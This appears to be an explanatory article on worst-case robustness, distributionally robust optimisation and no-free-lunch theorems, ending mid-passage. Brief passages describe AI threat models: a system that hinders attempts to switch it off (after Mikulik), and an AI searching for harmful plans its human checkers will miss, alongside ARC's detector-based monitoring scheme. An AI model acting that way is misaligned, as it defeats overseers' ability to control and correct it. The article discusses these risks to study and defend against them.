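# Worst-case robustness over a chosen set of environments, and why no system can be guaranteed to behave well in all of them

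## What it means to be robust across environments

In machine learning and decision theory, a system is robust if it keeps working acceptably when its circumstances differ from those in which its makers built and tested it. A claim of robustness is incomplete until someone specifies which circumstances count. A bridge, for example, is robust only against winds up to a certain strength, and the same kind of limit applies to a program that sorts photographs or steers a car.

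A common way to define robustness is to choose a set of environments, find the one in which the system does worst, and check whether it does well enough there. This works adequately when the set is limited and there are good grounds for choosing it. If the set includes every possible environment, every system fails badly in at least one of them, so the test no longer separates good systems from bad ones. Researchers disagree about what to do in that case, and most of their proposals differ only in which environments they include and how they combine a system's performance across them.

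### Environments, risk and shift

An environment (many papers say "domain") is one possible situation or source of data that a system may face. Formally it is a probability distribution over what the system observes and, if the system acts, over what its actions lead to. Take a classifier, a program that assigns a label to an input. Its environment *e* is a distribution $P_e(X,Y)$ over pairs of an input *X*, such as a photograph, and the correct label *Y*, such as "cow". A loss function $\ell$ puts a number on each answer, higher for worse mistakes. The risk of the system in that environment is its expected loss there, which Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, write as

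$$R_e(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_e}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),\,y)\big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the system's adjustable parameters and $f_\theta(x)$ for its answer to the input $x$. A lower loss is better. The loss function is the same in every environment, so only the data differ.

A system learns from examples drawn from its training environments and then has to perform in test environments. In the hard version of the problem, it gets no data from the test environments during training, labelled or unlabelled. Any difference between the training and test environments is a distribution shift. The standard training method, empirical risk minimisation, pools the examples from all the training environments and minimises the average loss. An environment that supplies 1% of the examples therefore gets 1% of the weight, however badly the system does in it.

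A standard example is an image recognition model that failed on cows standing on a beach because it had learned to rely on the background, such as a grassy field, and not just on the animal (Beery and colleagues, 2018, cited by Krueger and colleagues). If nearly every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, a rule based on the background has a low risk in the training environment, and minimizing the average loss does little to favor a rule based on horns and legs. The two rules make different predictions only when cows and grass don't appear together, as on a beach.

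Shifts come in two kinds, which can occur together. In a covariate shift, the frequency of the inputs changes but the right answer to each input stays the same. The beach is an example if *X* is the whole photograph, because a cow on sand is still a cow and such pictures have only become more common. One rule could in principle be right everywhere under covariate shift, and the difficulty is finding it. In a concept shift, the right answer to the same input changes. Suppose a company moves a mail filter from an office where the staff throw away a certain newsletter to one where the staff read it. If *X* is only the text of the message, no single rule can be the best in both offices.

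Many methods assume that only the first kind of shift will happen. Krueger and colleagues point out that this assumption easily fails, notably when the label causes the input, as when a disease causes symptoms. If the disease becomes more common while its symptoms stay the same, the probability of the disease given the symptoms also rises, and a diagnostic rule tuned to the old frequency becomes inaccurate.

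### The worst case over a chosen set

Call the set of environments under consideration $\mathcal{F}$. The literature knows it as the perturbation set, the uncertainty set or the ambiguity set. The worst-case risk of a system is the largest risk that it has anywhere in $\mathcal{F}$:

$$R_{\mathcal{F}}(\theta) = \max_{e \in \mathcal{F}} R_e(\theta)$$

The designer then looks for the $\theta$ that minimises this number. When the members of $\mathcal{F}$ are probability distributions, as they are here, this is called distributionally robust optimisation (DRO).

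The formula has two uses that are easy to confuse: testing a system and choosing between systems. A system passes the test if its worst-case risk stays below a given threshold. To choose between systems, we rank them by worst-case risk and pick the one with the lowest. That system can still fail the test, and it will whenever the set contains an environment in which no available system keeps its risk below the threshold.

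Minimising a maximum involves two opposing searches, one for the environment in which a system does worst and one for the system whose worst case is least bad. A recent example comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes a scheme in which a detector flags a model's catastrophic outputs. One optimisation adjusts a distribution over inputs to make the detector fire as often as possible, while another simultaneously adjusts the model to make it fire less often. If the first optimisation misses the worst distribution, the estimated maximum is too low and the model looks safer than it is.

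Whether a system counts as robust depends on which environments are in $\mathcal{F}$, and the formula doesn't specify how to choose them. Krueger and colleagues state that generalising to arbitrary test domains is impossible, so the choice of set encodes the designer's assumptions about what the system might meet. The classifier that looks for grass does well if the set contains only pastures, but fails if beaches are added. The designer could not have worked out from pasture photographs alone that beaches should be included.

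A single number can also hide how a system fails. In *2-D Robustness*, Mikulik (2019) considers a trained system that pursues an objective of its own, and describes two ways it can score badly in a new situation. It may simply break, or it may competently pursue something other than what its makers wanted. He thinks the second failure is more dangerous in general, since a capable system of that sort might hinder attempts to switch it off. He would keep two axes, roughly capability and alignment, but admits that nobody yet has an obvious way to measure them separately. This concern applies more to the choice of loss function than to the worst-case criterion itself. A loss that counts only whether the task got done can give both failures the same score, but the difference shows up in the risk if the loss also counts the damage.

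### Four systems and four ways to choose

A small example with fictitious numbers shows how much the choice of criterion matters. There are four candidate systems, P, Q, R and S, and four environments, which come up with probabilities 0.6, 0.3, 0.09 and 0.01. These probabilities are separate from those within an environment, which the risk already averages over. The first four columns of numbers give each system's risk in each environment, and the last four summarize those risks in different ways.

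| System | Env. 1 (0.6) | Env. 2 (0.3) | Env. 3 (0.09) | Env. 4 (0.01) | Average | Worst case | Largest regret | 95% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 2 | 3 | 40 | **1.87** | 40 | 5 | 3 |
| Q | 10 | 10 | 10 | 35 | 10.25 | **35** | 9 | 10 |
| R | 3 | 3 | 4 | 38 | 3.44 | 38 | **3** | 4 |
| S | 2 | 2 | 2 | 60 | 2.58 | 60 | 25 | **2** |

The average multiplies each risk by the probability of its environment and adds up the products:

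- P: 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.09 × 3 + 0.01 × 40 = 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.27 + 0.4 = 1.87
- Q: 6 + 3 + 0.9 + 0.35 = 10.25
- R: 1.8 + 0.9 + 0.36 + 0.38 = 3.44
- S: 1.2 + 0.6 + 0.18 + 0.6 = 2.58

P is best. Its risk of 40 in environment 4 adds only 0.4 to the total.

A system's worst case is the largest figure in its row, which for all four systems comes from environment 4. Q has the best worst case, at 35. But Q is only five points better than P in environment 4, which comes up once in a hundred times, and seven to nine points worse in the other three. If the relative probabilities of those three stay the same, P has the lowest average until the probability of environment 4 reaches about 45 percent. R then has the lowest average up to roughly 70 percent, and Q has it only above that.

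Regret is how much worse a system does in an environment than the best system for that environment would do. Among these four, the best risks are 1, 2, 2 and 35. Subtracting them from each row leaves the regrets:

- P: 0, 0, 1, 5
- Q: 9, 8, 8, 0
- R: 2, 1, 2, 3
- S: 1, 0, 0, 25

R has the smallest maximum regret, at 3. It is not the best system in any environment or by any of the other three measures, but its loss is never more than 3 above the lowest in that environment. Regret excludes most of the loss in environment 4, because even the best of the four systems has a loss of 35 there.

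The 95 percent quantile is the lowest risk level that a system stays within in at least 95 percent of cases. For S that level is 2, because environments 1, 2 and 3 together make up 99 percent of cases and S has a risk of 2 in each of them. The level is 3 for P, 4 for R and 10 for Q. So S is best, and it would still be best if its risk in environment 4 were 60,000, since the quantile does not depend on how bad the remaining one percent is. At 99.5 percent, environment 4 has to count, so the quantile equals the worst case and Q is best again.

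None of these answers is a miscalculation. They follow from different ideas of what the designer owes to environment 4.

The worst case does not use the probabilities, which makes it attractive when nobody knows them, but it is very sensitive to the list of environments. Removing environment 4 changes the worst cases to 3, 10, 4 and 2 for P, Q, R and S, so S, the system with the most dangerous failure in the table, becomes the most robust. Alternatively, the designer could keep environment 4 but merge it with environment 3, using nine parts of environment 3 to one part of environment 4. The risks in the merged environment are 6.7 for P, 12.5 for Q, 7.4 for R and 7.8 for S. Each is the highest in its row, so P becomes the most robust. Which system counts as most robust therefore depends on how finely the designer divides the world into environments, even when the world itself is unchanged.

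### An exchange about "all situations"

Listing every environment is not a workable way to avoid arguing over which ones to include. The reason came up in the comments on Demski (2021), *Refactoring Alignment (attempt #2)*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers. The post charts sets of sub-goals that would together produce an AI system that behaves as people want. One route relies on generalisation: the system does well in training and is robust, so it does well in general. By robustness, Abram Demski meant good performance, by the standard used in training, in a wide range of circumstances.

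One commenter favoured a modest form of this approach, in which a system has to get things right only in the situations that actually happen. The commenter added that its makers can retrain it after a limited time, which limits how far the world can drift in between. The commenter also suggested practical safeguards, such as training against deliberately difficult inputs and using ensembles of models that act only when all of them agree. The commenter conceded that this is not "clean", since it gives no formal guarantee, but thought that "an actual literal guarantee is pretty doomed anyway". It is hard, on this view, to define "all situations" in a way that avoids the no-free-lunch theorem, the result that no learner does well across all possible problems. The commenter did suggest that "you could get a probabilistic definition based on the simplicity prior", which gives more weight to environments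 with short descriptions.

Another commenter agreed and stated the options more precisely. Someone who wants a clean guarantee can get around the theorem in two ways. They can assume a probability distribution for the inputs, or they can specify a perturbation set, which is the set of test environments the guarantee is meant to cover.

Demski replied that ideas lie on a spectrum from clean to not clean, and that he leaned further to the clean side than the first commenter did. He also weakened his requirement in the revised post, asking only that the system's objective generalise "acceptably". He deliberately left that word open, hoping that acceptable generalisation is easier to get than exactly correct generalisation. This relaxes the threshold in the formula but leaves the set $\mathcal{F}$ as undefined as before.

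These are remarks in a comment thread and prove nothing, but the either-or is a good guide to what each criterion needs as input. The worst case needs a set of environments, and the average and the quantile also need probabilities. A bound on the worst case covers every environment in the set, including the rare ones, but a probabilistic guarantee based on a quantile allows failures wherever the weight is small enough. S would satisfy such a guarantee even with a risk of 60 in environment 4. The either-or doesn't cover regret, which also needs a set but changes what the designer measures in it.

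The main positions differ in how they choose the environments and how they judge performance across them. On the oldest and simplest view, the designer fixes the set in advance, from knowledge of the application, and minimises the worst risk in it. Others, including Krueger and colleagues, infer the set from the differences among several training environments, assuming that later shifts will resemble the earlier ones, perhaps in exaggerated form. Defenders of regret keep the set but compare a system with the best achievable performance in each environment, so that an environment in which every system does badly no longer determines the result. Others weight environments by how likely they are and tolerate a failure if it is rare enough. When nobody can supply the probabilities, one proposal is to weight all computable environments by simplicity, giving more weight to those that a shorter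 program can generate. Still others would have the learner keep several models of the world, discard a model when the evidence against it is strong enough, and prepare for the worst of those that remain.

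## Why no learner can do well in every possible environment

Each of these proposals leaves some environments out or gives them little weight. The no-free-lunch theorems explain why. An example with four photographs illustrates the idea behind them.

### Two known labels and two unknown ones

Suppose that photographs differ only in whether the animal has horns and whether it stands on grass or sand, which makes four possible inputs. The training examples cover two of them, a horned animal on grass labeled "cow" and a hornless animal on sand labeled "not a cow". A learner is a procedure that turns training examples into a classifier. The classifier must also label the two inputs missing from the examples, a horned animal on sand and a hornless animal on grass.

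Each of those two might or might not be a cow, so four labelings fit the training examples, and each labeling follows from a simple rule. The last column gives the score of a classifier that looks only for horns.

| True rule | Horns on sand | No horns on grass | Correct answers of the horns classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cow has horns | cow | not a cow | 2 |
| A cow has horns and stands on grass | not a cow | not a cow | 1 |
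| A cow has horns or stands on grass | cow | cow | 1 |
| A cow stands on grass | not a cow | cow | 0 |

A classifier that looks only for grass gets 0, 1, 1 and 2 answers right. The two remaining classifiers call both animals cows or neither a cow, and each also gets two right under one labeling, none under another and one under the other two. So whatever the learner does, its classifier gets half the answers right on average over the four labelings and none right in the worst case. If we treat each labeling as an environment and the share of wrong answers as the risk, all four classifiers have a worst-case risk of 1, so the worst-case criterion cannot rank them.

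Tossing a coin for each unseen photograph is slightly better in one sense, because the expected score is one out of two whichever rule is true. No randomised learner can guarantee a higher expected score, because its average over the four labelings is also one out of two, and its lowest expected score cannot exceed that average.

Most people would correctly say that horns are the better guide, but they know this from their experience with cows, not from the two training examples. Suppose the designer uses that knowledge only to rule out the last row, where grass alone determines what counts as a cow. Excluding this one environment breaks the tie, because the horns classifier now gets at least one answer right in every remaining environment, while each of the other three still gets both wrong in one of them.

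Extra data doesn't help as long as some inputs remain unseen. Twenty yes-or-no features allow 1,048,576 different inputs. After a classifier trains on a million different labelled examples, 48,576 inputs remain unseen. Whatever labels it gives those inputs, the opposite labels fit the training examples just as well.

### The average form

David Wolpert published the first of these theorems in 1996, for learning from examples, and in 1997 he and William Macready published similar ones for optimisation. In this form, all learners do equally well on unseen inputs once we average over every possible problem with equal weight. A compact version comes from Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*. Let $X$ be a finite set of inputs and $Y$ a finite set of labels, and let every function from $X$ to $Y$ be equally likely to be the true labeling. Then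 for every learner and every choice of training inputs, the expected share of wrong answers on the remaining inputs is

$$\frac{|Y|-1}{|Y|}$$

where $|Y|$ is the number of labels. This is one half for two labels and nine tenths for the ten digits. The proof needs only one observation. Giving every labeling equal weight amounts to picking the label of each input by a separate fair draw, so the labels in the training examples carry no information about the others. Any answer on an unseen input is right with probability $1/|Y|$.

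Feedback after each prediction makes no difference. In *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) imagine someone who predicts each morning whether breakfast will be tasty and then finds out. Three mornings have eight possible histories and 128 possible prediction rules. Across the eight histories, every rule makes no mistakes in one, one mistake in three, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one. This is because each prediction is right under one outcome and wrong under the other, so for any given rule, each sequence of right and wrong predictions occurs in exactly one history.

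The equality depends on how the loss counts mistakes. Suppose the label is 0 or 1, the classifier may answer with any number in between, and the loss is the squared difference. An answer of one half always has a loss of 1/4, while an answer of 0 or 1 has an average loss of 1/2. Answering one half is therefore better on average, even though the training examples are as uninformative as before. The equality can also fail when some mistakes are worse than others. If eating a poisonous mushroom is a hundred times worse than throwing away an edible one, a rule that calls every mushroom poisonous does better than a coin toss.

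The optimisation theorem concerns a search procedure that tries one point after another, looking for a good value of an unknown function $f$. If $\Phi$ measures how good the values found in the first $m$ tries are, then

$$\sum_f \mathbb{E}(\Phi \mid f, m, \mathcal{A}) = \text{constant}$$

where the sum runs over all possible functions and the constant does not depend on the search procedure $\mathcal{A}$. Take three boxes, each of which may or may not contain a prize, which makes eight possible fillings. Someone who opens the boxes one by one finds a prize at the first attempt in four of the fillings, at the second in two and at the third in one, and in the last filling there is no prize. This holds for any order of opening, including an order that depends on what was in the earlier boxes. A more surprising consequence comes from Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch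 theorems?*. If the goal is to find low values, a procedure that always moves uphill beats one that moves downhill on as many functions as it loses, once we weight each win by its size.

### The worst-case form

Someone who wants a guarantee has little use for an average over all problems. The better-known textbook theorem, from Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, is about the worst case and puts no weights on problems at all. Hirata (2026), in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*, gives a proof that a computer has checked line by line. There are two labels, and the learner gets $m$ examples, fewer than half the number of possible inputs. For every learner there is then an environment with two properties:

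- Some classifier makes no mistakes in it.
- With probability at least 1/7 over the draw of the training examples, the learner's classifier has a risk above 1/8.

The probabilities here concern which training examples the learner happens to get. Harvey (2018), in *Machine Learning Theory*, has a short proof:

1. Make all inputs equally likely and label each one by tossing a coin.
2. Draw a new input. The learner has seen fewer than half of them, so this one is unseen with probability at least 1/2, and then the classifier is wrong half the time. Its expected risk is therefore at least 1/4.
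3. This figure is an average over all the coin-toss labelings. At least one particular labeling must reach the average, so fix that one.
4. Let $q$ be the probability that the risk exceeds 1/8. The risk is at most 1 in those cases and at most 1/8 in the others, so its mean is at most $q + (1-q)/8$. A mean of at least 1/4 requires $q \geq 1/7$.

The theorem can also be stated with other fractions. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) uses a risk of 1/10 and a probability of 1/10. These numbers may look mild because they apply to a learner that has seen nearly half of all possible inputs. For a learner that has seen at most a tenth, the same steps give an expected risk of at least 0.45 and a probability of about 37 percent that the risk exceeds 1/8. Real learners see a far smaller share of all possible images or texts.

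If the set of inputs is infinite, no number of examples is enough, because the proof builds the bad environment on only $2m$ of the inputs. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) applies a generalised version of the theorem to language models, with a set of more than $2m$ strings of text as the inputs.

The average form assumes equal weights on all problems and counts only unseen inputs. The worst-case form uses equal weights only to prove that a bad environment exists, and its risk covers all inputs, including those in the training set. Only the average form makes all learners equal, since under the worst-case form, a learner that ignores its data and always outputs the right labeling makes no mistakes in the environment where another learner fails. That second learner fails in a different environment. Because the bad environment depends on the learner,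 the theorem doesn't identify a single environment in which every learner fails.

*Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) illustrates the average form with two curves that plot performance across all possible distributions. A general-purpose classifier has a flat curve and a specialised one has a peak, but the area under both is the same. This equality depends on weighting all distributions equally, but every curve is low somewhere regardless of the weighting.

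### When the environment changes after training

In both theorems, the learner's training examples and later tests come from the same source. The theorems don't cover a change of environment, and Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, warn against confusing the two cases. A learner may do badly because the problem has no pattern it can pick up, or because it is tested in a different environment from the one it learned perfectly in training.

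The same reasoning applies to a change of environment, but the result is harsher than in the textbook theorem because the number of examples no longer matters. Suppose the training environment contains only photographs of horned animals on grass and hornless animals on sand, while the test environment contains only photographs of horned animals on sand and hornless animals on grass. The learner can collect a billion training examples and reach a training risk of zero without finding out anything about the test environment.

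This is a covariate shift. If there is also a concept shift, the new environment may relabel even the two familiar photographs. There are then sixteen possible labelings instead of four, and for every classifier, one of them makes all four answers wrong.

Unlabelled examples from the new environment do not guarantee success, even if the right answers stay the same. Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved this in 2010 with impossibility theorems for domain adaptation, the task of carrying a classifier over to a new environment. In the photograph example, a thousand unlabelled pictures of horned animals on sand show that such animals exist but not whether they are cows.

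Labelled examples from several training environments help if at least one environment breaks the link between horns and grass. Otherwise the ambiguity remains. A learner may also be unable to reliably tell two candidate worlds apart even when their data are not identical. *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (2020), which concerns learning from several related tasks, uses a pair of worlds in which data from one will, with at least some fixed probability, fit the other better, so no learner can reduce its chance of picking the wrong world below a fixed level.

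### An agent that cannot try again

An agent, meaning a system that acts on its environment, may not get a second chance after a mistake, whereas a classifier that mislabels one photograph can usually go on to label the next. Suppose an agent has to open one of two valves. In the first environment, the left valve permanently floods the building, and in the second, the right one does. The two environments are otherwise identical, including everything the agent can observe before it acts. Opening the valve that causes the flood is a trap, meaning an action whose bad consequences cannot be undone.

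Let $p$ be the probability with which the agent's policy opens the left valve. The chance of ruin is $p$ in the first environment and $1-p$ in the second, so the worst-case chance of ruin is

$$\max(p,\,1-p) \geq \tfrac{1}{2}$$

with equality only if the agent tosses a fair coin. No amount of intelligence or computing power lowers this number. The only experiment that would reveal which valve is the trap is opening one of them.

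The figure of one half depends on which environments are in the set. If there are ten valves and ten environments, each with a different valve as the only safe one, the worst-case chance of ruin is at least nine tenths, because at least one valve has a one-tenth chance or less of being chosen. In the original two environments, adding a third option that is harmless in both, such as calling an engineer, reduces the worst-case chance of ruin to zero. But a set of every possible environment includes one in which calling the engineer causes the flood.

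Assigning probabilities to the environments would help, but only on average. If the left valve is the trap with probability 0.99, a policy that always opens the right valve has a 1 percent chance of ruin overall, but it is still certain to fail in the second environment, where the right valve is the trap. Measuring regret instead of loss doesn't remove the difficulty, because regret compares the policy with one made for the actual environment, which would never open the wrong valve.

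### A different limit: Rice's theorem

People sometimes confuse these results with Rice's theorem, from the theory of computation. The theorem concerns properties of what a program computes, such as "never outputs the word *cow*". If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has the property.

The proof uses the halting problem, which asks whether an arbitrary program ever finishes. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can solve it. One example is the property of never outputting *cow*. For any program, we can build a second one that runs the first silently and then outputs *cow*. The second program outputs *cow* exactly if the first one finishes, so an algorithm that could always detect the property would also solve the halting problem.

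Rice's theorem rules out a checker that gives the right verdict on every possible program, but it allows proofs about particular programs. A program whose only instruction is to print "not a cow" provably never prints anything else. Engineers can also write a program so that its proof is manageable, and reject any program that comes without a proof.

The no-free-lunch theorems hold for a different reason. In the example with the photographs, everything is finite and every case is easy to check, so Rice's theorem doesn't apply. The learner fails because it lacks information, which neither unlimited computing power nor a proof about the program would supply. For example, a proof that a policy opens the left valve half the time doesn't show whether the left valve is the trap.

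### Do the theorems leave every algorithm unjustified?

No one in this debate disputes the mathematics, but Wolpert concludes from it that nobody can formally justify ordinary cross-validation, the standard way to choose among several learning algorithms, without an assumption about which truths are likely. In his favourite example, one scientist trains each candidate algorithm on part of the data, tests it on the rest and picks the one with the fewest errors. Another picks the one with the *most* errors. Both procedures are rules that turn data into a classifier, so the average form applies to both. The second scientist's wins over all possible truths, weighted by margin, therefore equal the first's.

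The obvious reply is that not all labelings are equally likely in the real world. Goldblum and colleagues used trained neural networks to compress the labels of real datasets and found that they take up much less space than random labels would. This let them reject, with very high confidence, the hypothesis that the labels were drawn uniformly at random.

Wolpert uses equal weights as a tool for comparing algorithms and doesn't claim that the world is uniform. He writes that "in no sense" should the theorems "be interpreted as advocating such a distribution". He also argues that unequal weights don't by themselves favour any algorithm, as the photограphs example shows. Suppose a designer is certain that either horns alone or grass alone makes a cow, and thinks both equally likely. The other two rules have a weight of zero, so the weighting is far from uniform, but all four classifiers still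 average exactly one half. A classifier can average more than that only if the designer thinks one rule is more likely than the other. At 60 to 40 in favour of horns, the horns classifier averages 60 percent.

According to Wolpert, past data cannot show which learner will do better either. Two universes may produce the same data up to now and differ in every future experiment, and a scientist who does better in one will do worse in the other. This is David Hume's problem of induction, how to justify the belief that the future will resemble the past, applied to algorithms.

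Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that equal weights deserve no special status. Under equal weights, every possible next label remains equally likely however many examples a learner has seen, so choosing equal weights amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. They also see no reason to accept that learning problems are drawn from any distribution at all, and they think the burden of proof is on Wolpert to show that all algorithms are equivalent. They do accept the weaker claim, which doesn't depend on equal weights, that every algorithm that takes only data as its input fails to do well in some environment where another such algorithm does well.

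Their second answer is that many standard algorithms take a further input. Empirical risk minimisation, for example, needs a set of candidate classifiers $\mathcal{F}$ to choose from as well as data. They call this set a model, and it is where the user's assumptions go. If $\mathcal{F}$ is finite and the $n$ training examples are independent draws from the environment in which the classifier will work, the expected risk of the chosen classifier exceeds that of the best candidate by at most

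$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal{F}|}{2n}}$$

whatever the environment is. With a million candidates and 10,000 examples, this comes to about 0.026. The perverse version of the method, which picks the candidate with the *most* training errors, ends up equally close to the worst candidate. Relative to the same model, Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude, the ordinary method is justified and the perverse one is not.

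This is compatible with the two methods doing equally well on average because, when all labelings are equally likely, the best and the worst candidates both have a risk very close to one half. The ordinary method still gets near the best candidate, but that candidate does little better than guessing. The theorems also count different inputs, since Wolpert's leaves out those in the training set, but Sterkenburg and Grünwald show that this difference hardly matters in large problems. With 40 yes-or-no features, all combinations equally likely and fewer than a million examples, the two ways of counting differ by less than about one in a million.

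Their bounds also imply that the two methods are less evenly matched than a count of wins suggests. With a million candidates and 10,000 examples, the ordinary method can do worse than the perverse one by at most about 5 percentage points in expectation, in any environment. It can do better by almost 100 points if the candidates include a perfect classifier and its exact opposite. Wolpert himself speculates that such one-sided differences, which a comparison of averages cannot show, might eventually provide a rationale for cross-validation.

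So the reply succeeds against the claim that all algorithms are equally unjustified. Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge that it does not show that any particular model is right. The user still has to justify the choice of $\mathcal{F}$, then whatever that justification rests on, and so on, which leads back to Hume's problem of induction. Sterkenburg and Grünwald also admit that the separation of method from model is much less clear in deep learning, where the training procedure favours some of the many networks that fit the data.

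For robustness, the guarantee's most important limitation is that it assumes the training examples come from the same distribution as the later tests. A distribution shift violates this assumption. A classifier may come within 0.026 of the best candidate on the pastures and still be wrong about every animal on the beach. To extend the guarantee, the user would have to state which environments are plausible, as well as which classifiers are.

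### Impossible or trivial?

Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems act as their makers intend, have publicly disagreed about whether problems can be solved under worst-case assumptions. One argued that in machine learning this is usually impossible because of the no-free-lunch theorems. Another argued that it is trivial because brute-force search is already optimal in the worst case, and that progress therefore requires studying the average case.

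Both have a point, because the first means a system that passes the worst-case test and the second means one that ranks best by it. Suppose a prize is hidden in one of a thousand boxes. Any fixed order may reach the prize last, so opening the boxes from left to right has the best possible worst case. This optimal method takes no thought to find, but it may take a thousand attempts to reach the prize, which is no use to someone who has time for ten. Similarly, all four photograph classifiers are optimal in the worst case, even though each has a worst-case risk of 1. The optimal policy for the agent with the two valves is to toss a coin.

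The first researcher essentially replied that the method with the best worst case is usually unacceptably bad. A system that is acceptable in the worst case is also acceptable on average, since an average of risks cannot exceed the largest of them. But a system can be acceptable on average and unacceptable in the worst case, so a threshold for the worst case is more demanding than the same threshold for the average. A third participant thought low worst-case regret was a sensible goal even where good worst-case predictions are impossible.

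The first researcher still supported some worst-case assumptions, but suggested making them about one aspect of the environment at a time, while assuming something more definite about the rest. In the photograph example, a designer might assume that the background has no bearing on whether an animal is a cow, but let the frequency of grass and sand vary without limit. Of the four rules in the table, only "a cow has horns" satisfies that assumption and fits the training examples. That rule then makes no mistakes in any environment in the set, including one where every cow stands on a beach.

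## Minimising the worst case over a set fixed in advance

The designer in that last example picks the system with the lowest worst-case risk over a set fixed in advance. The no-free-lunch theorems do not count against this approach, because the set is much narrower than the ones in the theorems.

### Reasons for preparing for the worst

Minimising the worst case requires no probabilities, so it suits the maker of a self-driving car who knows that the car will meet fog, ice and roadworks but not how often. These frequencies also differ between Norway and Spain. If the risk stays below a threshold in each of these environments, it also stays below that threshold in every mixture of them.

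People give other reasons for assuming the worst, but only some of them support taking a maximum over environments. The one that fits the formula best is that something is searching for the system's failures. Suppose ten clever people check the plans of an AI system that is looking for a harmful plan they will miss, and only one plan in a million is both harmful and hard to spot. A plan drawn at random would almost certainly be safe, but the system can search many millions of plans and propose a harmful one that the checkers will miss, so the rarity of such plans is no protection. As in the formula, the designer commits to a system and the opponent then picks the environment, so the maximum should cover every environment the opponent can reach.

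A second good reason is generality, since a solution's bound for the hard case still holds in the easier ones. Cryptographers, for example, assume that an eavesdropper reads every message. Usually nobody does, but a method that keeps messages secret under this assumption also keeps them secret from an eavesdropper who catches only a few. The solution may still be a poor choice for the easier cases, as system Q was in the most common environment of the earlier example.

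The other reasons on the list call for something different:

- Most of the options may be bad. Training might produce a system with the wrong aims simply because most systems that do well in training have the wrong aims. But nobody is picking the worst of them, and if half were fine, the chance of a good result would be one half. This is a matter of proportions, so the average handles it.
- Many unlikely things may each be enough to ruin the outcome. With a hundred independent failures that each have a probability of 1 percent, the chance that at least one occurs is about 63 percent. The designer should combine the probabilities here, since a maximum looks at only one failure at a time.
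- Extra work may matter most in worlds that are worse than expected. If the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, effort changes it most where it is near 50 percent. Optimists should then work on surprisingly bad worlds, but pessimists should work on surprisingly good ones.
- People's plans tend to be too optimistic. That is a reason to correct the forecast, which is a much smaller step than replacing it with the worst case.

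The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) adds an argument from how people choose. In Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 thought experiment, one urn holds 50 red and 50 blue balls, and another holds red and blue balls in unknown proportions. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn, whichever colour they must bet on. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn can explain this, because if red were less likely than one half, blue would be more likely than one half and the second urn would be the better bet for blue. In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published a decision theory that fits this behaviour, in which a person judges each option by its expected utility under the worst distribution in a set. The experiment is evidence that people dislike unknown odds, but it doesn't show that they should.

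### From Wald's rule to Scarf's newsagent

The statistician Abraham Wald developed the worst-case rule in work published between 1939 and 1950, taking the idea from game theory. A decision maker moves first, knowing that an opponent who represents uncertainty will see the move and pick the worst state of the world. The rule is called maximin when applied to payoffs, because it maximises the minimum payoff, and minimax when applied to losses.

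Wald's rule can lead to extreme caution if the opponent may choose any single outcome. Suppose a newsagent buys papers for 1 each, sells them for 5 and throws away any unsold copies. Demand might be zero on any given day, so ordering none gives the best worst case.

In 1958, Herbert Scarf studied this kind of inventory problem under a milder assumption, and Kuhn and colleagues report that many regard his study as the first paper on DRO. The seller knows the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of demand but nothing else about its distribution. The opponent now picks a distribution with that mean and standard deviation, and the seller wants the highest average profit under the worst one. For a price $p$ and a cost $c$, and as long as the margin is large enough to make ordering worthwhile, the best order is

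$$\mu + \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\sqrt{\frac{p-c}{c}} - \sqrt{\frac{c}{p-c}}\right)$$

If demand has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, this comes to 115 papers. In the worst distribution for that order, demand is 90 on 80 percent of days and 140 on the rest. The newsagent then sells 95 papers a day on average and makes an average of 5 × 95 − 115 = 360. No other order guarantees as much, and an order of 100 guarantees only 350.

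If demand actually follows a bell curve, the best order is about 117 papers, with an average profit of 372, and the cautious order of 115 earns only about 0.1 less. The opponent is much weaker than before because the mean and standard deviation rule out a run of days with no customers.

In 1973, Allen Soyster introduced robust optimisation, which uses sets of outcomes instead of probability distributions. Other researchers neglected it until the late 1990s, when they took it up. They then combined it with Scarf's idea, and in the 2010s began to build the sets from data.

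### What goes into the set

The main families of sets differ in what the designer has to know, and each leaves out shifts that another would include.

The simplest such set is built from known groups. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) divides bird photographs into four groups: water birds and land birds, each on a water or a land background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training photographs showed a water bird on land. The set contains every mixture of the four groups, including one that consists entirely of water birds on land. The risk on a mixture is a weighted average of the group risks, so it can't exceed the largest of them. The worst case over infinitely many mixtures is therefore the risk on the worst single group, which is the maximum of four numbers. This method assumes that the designer has found the groups that matter and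 labelled the training examples accordingly. It also assumes that only the proportions of the groups will change, so it doesn't cover a photograph outside all four groups, such as one of a water bird in a city street.

Scarf's set is a moment set, which contains every distribution with a given mean, standard deviation or similar summary. The designer needs only these few numbers, but very different distributions can share them, so the set always includes some implausible ones that plenty of past data would rule out. In 2010, Erick Delage and Yinyu Ye dealt with the related problem that the mean and variance are themselves only estimates. They let the mean vary within a region around its estimate and put an upper limit on the spread.

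A divergence ball starts from a reference distribution, usually the training data, and contains every distribution within a certain distance of it. If the reference gives case $i$ the probability $p_i$ and another distribution gives it $q_i$, the divergence between them is

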